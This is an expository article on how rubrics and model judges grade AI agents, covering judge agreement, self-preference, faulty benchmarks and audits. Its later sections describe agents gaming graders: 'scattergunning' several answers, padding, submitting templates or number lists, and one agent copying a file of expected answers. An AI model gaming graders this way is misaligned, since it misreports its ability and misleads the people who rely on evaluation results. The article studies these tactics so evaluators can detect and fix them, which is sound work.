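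A panel of different models should correct consistent errors better, because the models tend to be wrong about different cases. SLR-Eval uses three judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and runs each three times. All nine verdicts on whether a criterion was met agreed in 85.8% of cases. Two people also graded a sample of the work. The panel's majority verdict agreed with the first person on 92.4% of criteria and with the second on 89.7%, compared with 91.3% and 88.5% for an average single verdict. The panel therefore improved agreement by only about one percentage point, using nine times as many calls.

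### How closely judges agree with people

In *SLR-Eval*'s sample of 852 verdicts, the two people agreed with each other on 89.6%, and a single model judge agreed with a person on 89.9%. Replacing a person with a judge would change about as many verdicts as replacing one person with another. For ShellBench, Koc and colleagues had people regrade a sample of criteria and obtained usable labels for 278. Their judge also agreed with people 89.9% of the time. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar figure, 89.3%, for 664 verdicts from a judge used in training.

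Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is when most verdicts fall one way. The first person in SLR-Eval marked only 27.7% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed with that person 72.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two graders would agree if each assigned verdicts at random at their usual rates. The second person marked 32.3% of the criteria as met. The expected agreement between the two people is therefore 0.277 × 0.323 + 0.723 × 0.677 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.896 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

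Percent agreement can be much higher than kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers, and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) points out. Suppose two graders each mark 98 of 100 criteria as met, but disagree about which two are unmet. They agree on 96 criteria, yet kappa is slightly below zero. It is best to report both measures:

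| Graders compared | Verdicts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents: judge and experts | 747 | 98.5% | 0.96 |
| RuVerBench: two groups of people | 2,458 | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| SLR-Eval: two people | 852 | 89.6% | 0.75 |
| SLR-Eval: single judge and a person | 852 | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| ShellBench: judge and people | 278 | 89.9% | 0.75 |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards*: judge and people | 664 | 89.3% | 0.76 |

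The kappa for APEX-Agents, calculated from its table of errors, is far above the others, probably because the judging is easier. Many criteria in APEX-Agents name a single figure, and the answers are short, whereas a judge in SLR-Eval has to decide whether an agent has described the same design flaw as the project's maintainers. The 98.5% therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of rubric grading.

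Neither measure shows whether the errors are false passes or false rejections. In SLR-Eval, the two people agreed on 763 criteria, and the panel matched them on 95.8% of these. All 32 of its errors were false rejections. The rates at which the two people gave credit imply they agreed that about 211 criteria were met, so the panel wrongly rejected about 15% of those. At that rate, perfect work on a task with 30 criteria would almost never pass all of them. SLR-Eval uses a weighted average rather than requiring every criterion to pass, so these errors lower the scores without reducing them to zero. The panel put pairs of agents in the same order as the first person on 12 of 14 tasks, and as the second on 11.

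ShellBench does require a full pass, and its judge's fails were also less reliable than its passes. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes and 10 of 17 fails. Koc and colleagues report that 17.1% of all attempts failed at least one safety criterion, and some of those fails are probably mistaken. But passes are much more common than fails, so even a small share of mistaken passes could mean the judge missed many real failures. The sample is too small to show whether 17.1% is too high or too low.

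### Why agreement among judges isn't enough

Checking a judge against experts is expensive, so a developer might compare judges with each other instead. If the judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and the developer could rewrite it until they agree. Han and Kim tested whether this brings the judges' grades closer to people's.

A panel of three Claude models, one OpenAI model and one Google model judged material that people had already rated. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, also rewrote the parts of each rubric that the panel disagreed about most. For comparison, it rewrote an equal number of other parts chosen at random.

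On news summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5, rewriting the disputed parts of the rubric raised the judges' agreement with each other from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two graders. Rewriting other parts had almost no effect. But the judges' correlation with the experts' ratings did not improve, changing by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a set of dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance. The HealthBench result is weak evidence, because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the cases.

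For example, suppose a criterion requires the force majeure memo to say whether the tariff raises the supplier's costs "substantially", and the judges disagree about whether a 12% increase is substantial. If an editor defined the word as more than 10%, the judges would all agree, but they would all be wrong if the lawyer who wrote the criterion had the contract's 20% threshold in mind. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then asking people or going back to the original instructions to decide what those criteria mean.

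Judges can also make the same mistake without any editing. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a response does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary test, two of the five judges marked it as met for a response that consisted entirely of questions asking for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed the requirement but still marked the criterion as met. Negative wording like this makes it easy to reverse a verdict by accident, so it seems safer to write criteria for which "met" means that the statement is true.

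### Self-preference

A judge may also favor its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models produce answers and then judge each other's and their own. To know the right verdicts, they first used criteria that a program can check, such as an instruction to use no commas or a test that a piece of code must pass. For each judge, they calculated

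self-preference ratio = false credit rate on its own work ÷ false credit rate on unrelated models' work

A judge that is equally lenient with its own responses and other models' responses has a ratio of 1. If a judge wrongly credits 6% of the unmet criteria in its own responses and 4% of those in other models' responses, the ratio is 1.5.

On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were too close to 1 to rule out chance. On the coding tests, most ratios were clearly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, but the ratio compares two small error rates, and 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on those tests were correct. Better models might also make mistakes that are harder to spot, and this would look like self-preference. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared answers that were about equally hard to judge, and GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

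Self-preference had a clearer effect on scores on HealthBench. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The two Llama models did not strongly favor themselves. No program can check these criteria, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority of five judges, not with physicians. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe faults and for subjective matters such as communication than for factual accuracy.

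On the simple instructions, self-preference was much weaker when judges graded against rubric criteria than when they chose the better of two answers. Using a panel of five models from different families reduced it further but didn't remove it.

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash was both the judge and the top-ranked agent on APEX-Agents, one percentage point ahead of GPT-5.2. Vidgen and colleagues found one case of false credit among the 84 labels for its own work, and consider this in line with the other agents. One error is too few to determine whether the judge favors its own work. Any bias should be small because the criteria are mostly factual, but even a small bias could account for a one-point lead.

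## Faults in the tasks and rubrics themselves

Even a perfect judge would apply a faulty rubric as the expert wrote it. Suppose a client wants to buy a bakery chain and asks how much to pay for the shares. The business as a whole is worth $80 million. It has $20 million of debt and $5 million of cash, so its net debt is $15 million and the shares are worth 80 − 15 = $65 million. An expert turns this into a task with a prompt, a gold output and a rubric, and a mistake in any of them can distort the scores.

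### Faults that fail good work

If the expert takes the debt from last year's accounts, where it was $24 million, the gold output will give a price of $61 million. An agent that uses the current accounts will then fail, while one that repeats the expert's mistake will pass. A wrong gold output therefore lowers most scores, but it can also rank a careless agent above a careful one. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that flawed benchmarks can promote weak models and penalize better ones.

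One question in MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images, shows an *Annunciation* by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of building it was painted for. The stored answer is a royal palace. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that Fra Angelico painted it for a convent, so a model that recognizes the painting is marked wrong.

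An ambiguous prompt also lowers scores. Some accountants would count the $6 million the bakery chain owes on its shop leases as debt and put the price at $59 million. If the prompt doesn't mention leases and the rubric accepts only $65 million, those accountants would fail. In a real project they would ask the client, which agents in APEX-Agents can't do.

Task writers have trouble seeing such gaps because they know what they meant. In *BENCHGUARD*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute many benchmark errors to this "curse of knowledge". They had language models check ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed in several rounds. The models still found 12 faults that the creators confirmed, some of which made a task impossible.

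Sometimes the prompt is clear but the rubric accepts only one of several good answers. Suppose the chain may owe some unpaid tax. One lawyer would reduce the price, and another would have the seller promise to cover the bill. If the criterion requires a lower price, the second lawyer loses credit for sound advice. A task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, had this kind of fault. It required the agent to run an old version of Windows so that a program could send it key presses. The test connected through one file path, which was not given in the prompt, and failed every other working set-up.

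These faults matter more as agents improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks, spread evenly, are impossible to pass. An agent that would otherwise pass 24% loses about one percentage point. An agent that would otherwise pass 90% drops to 85.5%, and about a third of its failures are on impossible tasks. A developer who studied those failures to improve the agent would waste a lot of time.

### Faults that pass bad work

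Suppose the chain's largest customer can cancel its contract if the chain is sold. A buyer would need to know this, but if the rubric covers only the price calculation, a memo can get full marks without mentioning the contract. A missing criterion raises scores, and nobody can tell from the results because the agents appear to be doing well.

τ-bench, which tests whether agents can serve customers, shows how far this can go. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database hasn't changed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that an agent that does nothing at all passes every one of these tasks. With 38%, it beats an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. The tasks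 lacked a criterion that the agent must tell the customer why the change isn't possible.

Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and the grader should pass the work if and only if the agent completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws under the first requirement, seven under the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

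A criterion can also be present but too easy to meet. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites, and one of those attacks uses a database command called SLEEP. The grader searched the database log for the word without checking that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. In the bakery task, an equivalent criterion would be that the memo "mentions the customer contract", which a memo could meet by listing the contract among the documents reviewed.

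### Repeated facts and diluted errors

A rubric can have the right criteria but weight them badly. Suppose a client wants a spreadsheet, a memo and slides, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Three of them require the correct net debt, once in each file, and the other seven each cover a different fact. One agent gets the net debt right but three of the other facts wrong. Another gets only the net debt wrong, in all three files. Both agents score seven out of ten, although the first got three facts wrong and the second got one wrong.

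| | Facts wrong | Score with ten criteria | Score with one criterion per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the right net debt | 3 of 8 | 70% | 62.5% |
| Agent with the wrong net debt | 1 of 8 | 70% | 87.5% |

Shi and colleagues found a rubric that scored the same figures repeatedly in one of Scale AI's own training tasks. The agent had to turn a messy dataset into a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck, and the rubric scored the figures in all three. This repetition raises one agent's score, lowers another's, and hides the difference between them.

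Work can score highly despite an error that makes it useless if the rubric gives that error too little weight. Suppose an agent writes a memo advising a client on what to pay for a business. It calculates the net debt correctly but adds it to the value of the business instead of subtracting it, so it recommends paying $95 million, which is $30 million too much. If the final price is worth 2 of the rubric's 25 points and everything else is right, the memo scores 92%.

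To test for this problem, Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 graders made up of programmatic checks. All 603 gave full marks to the reference answers, which is the usual test of a grader. For 38 tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the deliverable, which would make it worthless to a professional, and graded it again.

None of the 38 graders failed the altered document, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 marked the relevant item as wrong, but the weighted average limited the drop in score to between 0.4% and 10.7%. Failing one of 250 equally weighted criteria would lower the score by 0.4%.

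A full-pass rule or a hard gate on the main number would have failed the 13 documents whose error the graders had detected. Neither would have caught the other 25, because no check registered the change. The result comes from graders that models wrote for one company's training data, so it doesn't show how often rubrics by human experts have the same fault. A wrong answer to the Kenvue task, for instance, would certainly fail. But the test shows that giving full marks to a gold output is very weak evidence that a grader works, since a grader that gave full marks to everything would do the same.

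### How common the faults are

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (not the FinProBench group) built Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool that looks for faults on a large scale. One agent gathers a benchmark's files. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, reads each task's prompt, reference answer and grading code, and reports any faults it finds, along with the files that show them.

The auditor rates each fault by imagining that five experienced people in the field receive only the prompt. A fault is major if no amount of expertise would tell them what they need to do to pass. It is minor if they could work it out with some effort, although some would choose another reasonable interpretation and fail. A clear task that is merely difficult has no fault. In May 2026, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues published results for 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including these:

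| Field | Tasks audited | Major fault | Minor fault only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| All nine fields | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

In mathematics benchmarks, where a program can check a numerical answer against the stored one, 65% of the major faults were in the prompts. In safety and retrieval benchmarks, which often use rubrics and model judges, more than half of the faults were in the grading.

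The figure for professional work depends heavily on one benchmark about the oil and gas industry, where the auditor found major faults in 144 of 200 tasks. Without that benchmark, the figure would be about 31%. In GDPval, the auditor found major faults in 80 of the 220 tasks, only minor ones in another 95, and none in the remaining 45. An unclear prompt probably does less harm in GDPval than in most benchmarks, because a human comparing two deliverables can accept either interpretation. The auditor also found major faults in 34 of 100 tasks from TheAgentCompany. The audit didn't cover APEX-Agents.

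These percentages are based on faults that a language model reported, so they are only as accurate as its judgement. In one of several checks by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, experts reviewed 56 of the reported major faults, from 12 well-known benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the same rates held everywhere and each flagged task had only one reported fault, the true share of tasks with major faults would be between 19% and 23%, not 25.7%.

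But the auditor also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed 21 problems with their tasks, and the auditor fully identified 14 of them and partially identified three more. For this comparison it could also read records of agents' attempts, which helps it find faults, so the main audit may have missed more. False alarms raise the estimated fault rate and missed faults lower it, and a rate of around a fifth to a quarter seems plausible for the whole collection. The rate for professional work is less certain because the reviewed sample included few such benchmarks.

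Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed every task with a reported fault and recalculated public leaderboards. Average scores rose by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, and by about 12.8 on DABstep, a test of financial data analysis. The top three agents on SWE-bench Verified kept their places, but two lower-ranked agents each moved eight places, one up and one down.

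The rise suggests that faults lower scores on these benchmarks more often than they raise them. But removing any group of unusually hard tasks would also raise the average. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked whether the auditor simply reported a fault whenever an agent failed. This is unlikely, because it also reported faults in many tasks that agents had passed. Still, tasks with complicated set-ups may be both harder and more prone to faults, so some of the ten points probably reflect the removed tasks' real difficulty rather than their faults.

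### Reviews by outsiders

Readers can't easily audit a benchmark themselves to decide whether to trust it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, began publishing benchmark reviews for them in October 2026. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the reviews aim to be a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Reviewers rate each benchmark as Verified or Flawed, or state that they don't have enough information.

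Two weeks after the launch, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported on eight more benchmarks in *The Epoch Brief*. One was Verified, three were Flawed, and four lacked enough information for a verdict. Eight is too few to estimate how common flawed benchmarks are. Outsiders can check only what a benchmark's owner lets them see, as the four without a verdict illustrate. Owners often keep tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also makes a wrong gold output harder for outsiders to find.

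An overall rating doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, or whether the faults affect the ranking. A list of faulty tasks is more useful for that. Reviewers can also look beyond whether each task is sound. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that high scores would not mean that AI could automate whole professions.

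### Whether a list of criteria can ever be complete

An expert can fix the bakery rubric by adding a criterion about the customer's right to cancel. Royce Sadler, an Australian scholar of university assessment, argued in 2009 that such repairs never end, because no list written in advance can cover everything that makes work good. An experienced marker knows far more criteria than anyone could write down, and many come to mind only when a piece of work violates them.

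Sadler also argued that qualities overlap and affect one another, so adding up separate marks can give a different result from judging the work as a whole. Markers sometimes find an essay brilliant even though it doesn't stand out on the individual criteria, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them. The bakery memo could state every required fact but put the customer's right to cancel on page 30, among paragraphs of standard legal text. The expert could add a criterion requiring the warning on the first page, but the next agent might put it there in language the client can't understand.

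Supporters of rubrics can reply that explicit criteria make grading consistent and open to challenge. A developer who thinks leases should count as debt can dispute the criterion that excludes them, but has nothing so specific to dispute if a grader gives the memo 6 out of 10 on overall impression. Two graders who work from impressions may also care about different things without knowing it. They can overlook the customer contract as easily as the rubric's author can, and afterwards nobody can tell whether they considered it. Benchmark audits also depend on explicit criteria, because an auditor can't compare a prompt with an unwritten rubric.

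Sadler's argument seems right about completeness, but it weakens some uses of rubrics more than others. If an expert has chosen the must-have criteria well, failing one is good evidence that the work is inadequate, whatever its other qualities, but meeting all of them is much weaker evidence that the work is good. The argument also identifies a disadvantage of fixed tests. A teacher who notices an unexpected fault in an essay can take it into account immediately, whereas a benchmark's owner has to write a new criterion and regrade every agent.

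### Finding and correcting faults

Independent baselining, as in the study by Vidgen and colleagues, is good at finding wrong gold outputs and ambiguous prompts. If an expert's careful work fails the rubric, either the work or the task is wrong, and a reviewer can find out which. But baselining won't reliably find a missing criterion, because good work passes whether or not the criterion exists.

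Corruption tests fill that gap. The rubric's author introduces one serious error into the gold output and grades it again. In the bakery task, the author could change the price to $95 million or delete the warning about the customer. If the score barely moves, the rubric needs another criterion, a larger weight or a hard gate. Shi and colleagues recommend running such a test on every grader before using it. The rubric's author could also grade an equally good answer that uses a different method. If it scores lower than the gold output, the rubric penalizes valid alternatives.

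Criteria that check the same fact should be merged. The bakery rubric could have one criterion for the correct net debt and another for whether all three files give the same figure, since an inconsistency between them is a separate fault. Shi and colleagues merge repeated criteria and score formatting separately from correctness. They also recalculate results from the agent's submitted files and use the reference answer only as a secondary check.

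Automated audits are cheap enough to run on every task. Auto Benchmark Audit cost about $0.60 per task, so checking all 480 tasks in APEX-Agents would cost around $290. Tu and colleagues checked 50 bioinformatics tasks with five models for less than $15. An expert still has to review the models' findings, because many are wrong, but reviewing a list of suspected faults takes much less time than redoing the tasks.

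Agents' answers can also help reveal faulty gold outputs. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong answer in the key, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. When good models agree with each other but not with the gold output, the gold output is worth checking. In professional tasks, they could also agree because they all misread the same document, so their agreement alone doesn't prove that the gold output is wrong.

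Corrections have to continue after release, because even a sound task can break. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, an earlier version of OSWorld 2.0, no longer worked because the websites they relied on had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. But fixing tasks changes what a score means, so each set of corrections needs a version number, and the benchmark's owner has to run the agents again.

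In September 2026, Mercor updated the task specifications, tools and environments for APEX-Agents 1.1. Claude Fable 5.1 led that version with a Pass@1 of 68.6%. The best score on the first version in January was 24.0%, but the increase reflects both better models and a changed test. Running an old model on the new version would help separate the two effects.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants owners to publish much more about such faults. He proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any requirements missing from the prompt, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. The score on the full set should stay alongside the second one. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues warn that a developer could otherwise use lists of faulty tasks to remove whichever ones its own model fails.

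## How agents earn credit without doing the work

In early July 2026, Mercor discovered that agents were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this scattergunning and applies the term only when the project's files determine a single answer.

The Kenvue task shows why an agent can earn credit by listing every candidate answer. The agent can use either the implied or the market share price, and either diluted or basic earnings, which gives four possible ratios. The criterion requires only that the reply state the correct ratio. If the reply lists all four, a judge that applies the criterion literally will mark it as met, even though the person who asked still doesn't know which ratio is correct.

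### How much a second answer is worth

Suppose an agent has narrowed a figure down to three candidates, with a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being right. A rubric that checks only for the presence of the right figure gives these chances of passing:

| Answers in the reply | One criterion | Three criteria, all required |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest | 50% | 12.5% |
| The two likeliest | 80% | 51.2% |
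| All three | 100% | 100% |

The last column is for three independent figures with the same odds. Giving a second answer raises the share of criteria met from 50% to 80%, but it makes a full pass four times as likely. All-or-nothing scoring, usually the stricter rule, therefore increases the reward for hedging here. If all three criteria depend on one choice, such as which year's accounts to use, the chances of a full pass stay at 50%, 80% and 100%.

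Agents that know the least can gain the most from listing alternative answers. An agent whose best guess has a 95% chance of being right can raise its chance of earning credit by at most 5 percentage points, while one whose best guess has a 20% chance can raise it by up to 80. Listing alternatives can therefore hide real differences between agents.

A judge can remove the advantage by giving hedged answers no credit, but only if it catches enough of them. If it catches a share d, the agent above passes a single criterion with probability 1 − d by listing all three candidates, compared with 50% if it commits to one. Committing therefore gives the agent a better chance of passing only if the judge catches more than half of such answers. For the agent whose best guess has a 20% chance of being right, the judge has to catch more than 80%.

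What the judge is asked to assess also matters. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had two models answer exam questions in free text and told them to include several answers when unsure. Four models, including those two, then judged whether each response as a whole matched a reference answer. The hedged responses usually scored lower than ordinary ones, as did responses that gave the right answer first and then contradicted it. The hedged responses are a weak test of scattergunning because some were vague and never stated the exact answer. The contradictory responses are a better test, and they suggest that a judge can resist the tactic if it has to assess the whole response rather than search it for a fact.

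Mercor had considered the possibility months earlier. In *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (February 2026), Foody, Vidgen and colleagues reported that a newly trained model's final answers averaged 1,956 tokens, up from 631 before training, and concluded that the model was not just scattergunning. But length is a poor test of scattergunning, because a second valuation might add only ten tokens to a memo, and a long answer can commit to a single figure throughout.

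### The repairs in version 1.1

Mercor removed or withheld scattergunning models' scores while it worked on a fix. In September 2026 it released APEX-Agents 1.1, which changed the tasks, the judge and the agents' instructions.

Demanding a single answer is fair only if the task has one. Mercor's experts audited the tasks three times, twice to check that each had a single, well-specified answer and then once to check that the clarifying information in the project files was fair. Mercor kept 80 tasks per profession, with 955 criteria in total.

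Most of the clarifications are in emails, spreadsheets and other project documents. Bennett and colleagues wanted agents to look for them the way a professional would search old files for the firm's conventions. Their example is a model of a leveraged buyout, a purchase that the buyer funds mostly with debt. A banker could base a figure on the median or the mean, but would normally choose one instead of handing in both versions. An agent that isn't sure which to use should look for the team's preference.

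The new judge is DeepSeek-V4-Flash. To tune it, the researchers hand-labelled 1,407 criteria from 337 runs and held back 354 of these criteria for testing. They used GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites the judge's instructions and keeps the versions that work best. The judge gives no credit for a criterion on which the agent scattergunned, but grades the rest of the answer normally. An agent that scatterguns on one of four criteria can therefore score 75%, though it can't pass the task.

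Finally, the standing instructions now define scattergunning and warn agents that it scores zero.

### What the stricter judge gets wrong

On the 354 test criteria, the new judge caught far more scattergunning than an ordinary judge, but its false rejection rate was higher, at 8.0% compared with 5.3%. Bennett and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile, partly because the new judge was more accurate than the average of three human graders. The human graders also found the task hard, because a hedge can look much like a harmless note in parentheses.

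If errors are independent, fully correct work passes a four-criterion rubric 80% of the time at the old rate and 72% at the new one.

The leaderboard suggests that the real loss is smaller. If the judge had an 8% error rate, even a flawless agent would pass a four-criterion task in all four runs only about 26% of the time, yet GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of the tasks in all four. The judge must therefore either make fewer errors on ordinary answers than on the test sample, or keep making them on the same criteria. If it keeps making them on the same criteria, some tasks would be almost impossible to pass, even with reruns.

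### Scores before and after the change

On version 1.1, some older models scored over 20 points lower than they did under an ordinary judge, even though the instructions had warned every agent. Most of the newest models lost no points. The results don't show how often the same models would hedge if a user didn't warn them.

Changes to the benchmark, as well as better models, affected the rise in the leading Pass@1 from 24.0% in January to Claude Fable 5.1's 68.6% in September. Clearer tasks raise scores, and Bennett and colleagues attribute the higher overall scores to them. The stricter judge lowers scores, more for some agents than others. Mercor also dropped half the tasks, so the remaining ones may be easier or harder than average.

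Mercor also updated the tools. It searched 26,302 trajectories for software packages that agents tried to use and installed every one that appeared at least 25 times. Such repairs can change scores considerably. In Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), fixes to the harness raised one small model's mean score on similar tasks from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training. Mercor also warns that version 1.1 results may not be comparable across different step limits. The leaderboard runs allow 100 steps, down from 250 in the January runs.

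By late November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on APEX-Agents with 84.2%, Gemini 4 Argon second with 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 third with 80.1%. Their intervals extend more than 4 points each way and overlap. The page doesn't label these figures as Pass@1 or mean scores. Mercor ranked version 1.1 by Pass@1 at its release, but its leaderboard page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, lists the mean score as the main measure. The difference between 68.6 and 84.2 is therefore not a reliable measure of two months' progress.

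### When a professional should hedge

Sometimes an agent should give more than one answer. The shares in the bakery chain are worth $65 million if its shop leases don't count as debt and $59 million if they do. If an email in the project says to leave leases out, the answer is $65 million. If nothing in the files shows how to treat the leases and the agent can't ask, a good memo gives both prices and explains the difference. Bennett and colleagues accept that a noncommittal answer is arguably correct when information is missing.

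Even when there is one answer, a client may want to know how much it depends on an assumption. A rubric can allow this with a criterion that tests what the memo recommends. Here are two possible criteria:

- Presence: The memo states a price of $65 million.
- Commitment: The memo recommends a price of $65 million and no other. It may mention another price only alongside the assumption that would lead to it.

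| What the memo says about the price | Presence | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| "The price is $65 million." | Met | Met |
| "The price is $65 million. If you decide to count the leases as debt, it falls to $59 million." | Met | Met |
| "The price is $65 million, $61 million or $59 million, depending on the accounts and the leases." | Met | Not met |

The second memo is probably the most useful of the three, but a judge that penalised every extra number would reject it. If the files don't settle the question of leases, the expert should instead require both prices and the reason they differ, and the first memo should fail. Whether hedging is a fault depends on the task, so a stricter judge without the audits could have penalised agents for noticing real gaps.

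Version 1.1 gives zero to both hedged answers and confident wrong ones, though most clients would prefer a hedged answer because it warns them of the doubt. A rubric could give partial credit for an honest hedge. If a correct answer earns 1 and a hedge earns 0.4, an agent can expect a higher score from admitting that it doesn't know only when its chance of being right is below 40%. The right amount of partial credit depends on how much harm a confident mistake would do.

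A score of zero is easier to defend in APEX-Agents because an agent can search the files to resolve its doubts. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched emails and chat in 93.1% of runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Kimi K3 gained the most from searching, with a 29.7% rise in Pass@1 at the task level. Agents may also be more careful in other ways in the runs where they search, so searching may not account for the whole gain.

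### Lists of numbers, copied prompts and blank templates

Scattergunning is one form of surface matching, in which work earns credit for containing the right words or numbers, however it uses them. Shi and colleagues describe cruder forms. If a grader looks for certain figures anywhere in a file, a list of numbers with no table or labels can get full marks. If a grader measures how much the text overlaps with an expected answer, an agent can score by copying the prompt into its report. If most checks only test whether files or sections exist, a blank template or the unedited original can score over 80%.

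These weaknesses are most obvious in programmatic checks, but model judges can have them too when a criterion is loosely worded. For example, a bare list of numbers can meet the criterion "The report includes the figure 4.2." It would not meet "The report gives sales in the northern region as $4.2 million," which requires the report to state what the number measures.

For blank templates, the rubric's author can grade the template first and measure how much of the remaining distance the agent covered:

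adjusted score = (agent's score − template's score) ÷ (100% − template's score)

If the template scores 80% and the agent scores 90%, the adjusted score is 50%. Removing the criteria that the template already meets would be cleaner, unless they test whether the agent has preserved something it shouldn't change.

Long replies can also earn extra credit, because a reply that mentions more things is likely to meet more criteria. HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations between clinicians and a chat assistant, adjusts its scores for length. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, a reply loses 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, and gains points at the same rate if it is shorter than that. A reply of 5,000 characters therefore loses 8.8 points. This discourages padding but would do little against scattergunning, since adding a second price in 50 characters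 would lower the score by only 0.15 points.

### Weak rubrics and cheating agents

An agent's unearned high score may come from a weak rubric, misconduct by the agent, or both. Shi and colleagues recommend investigating the two separately. They fix weak rubrics, flag agents that cheated, and never treat a weak rubric as proof of cheating.

Anyone can test a rubric by grading deliverables that deserve no credit, without running an agent. In Scale AI's task with a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck, most of the credit came from matching a set of expected files. An agent could therefore have scored highly by reproducing the expected values without cleaning the data, which was a fault in the grading whether or not any agent did so.

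A reviewer needs evidence from an agent's trajectory to establish that it cheated. In another of Scale AI's tasks, an agent had to write two reports on financial risk. It skipped the analysis, opened the file with the expected answers and copied them word for word. The reports looked perfect and passed. A better rubric wouldn't have helped, because the copied text would have met its criteria too. The developer has to block the agent's access to the file or check the trajectory for attempts to open it.

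Scattergunning usually leaves no such evidence. An agent may list three prices because it can't decide between them, or because training has taught it that listing several earns credit, and the reply looks the same either way. Bennett and colleagues wisely use a definition that leaves out motive, so their judge only has to decide whether the agent committed to an answer.

When agents find leaked answers, it helps to record whether the leak changed the result. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has a model read each trajectory and rate leakage from 0 to 3. A 2 means the agent could reach forbidden material, such as a solution, but this wasn't enough for it to pass. A 3 means the agent obtained the answer and passed as a result. A forbidden web search counts as a minor violation even if it finds nothing useful.

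### Public rubrics and leaked answers

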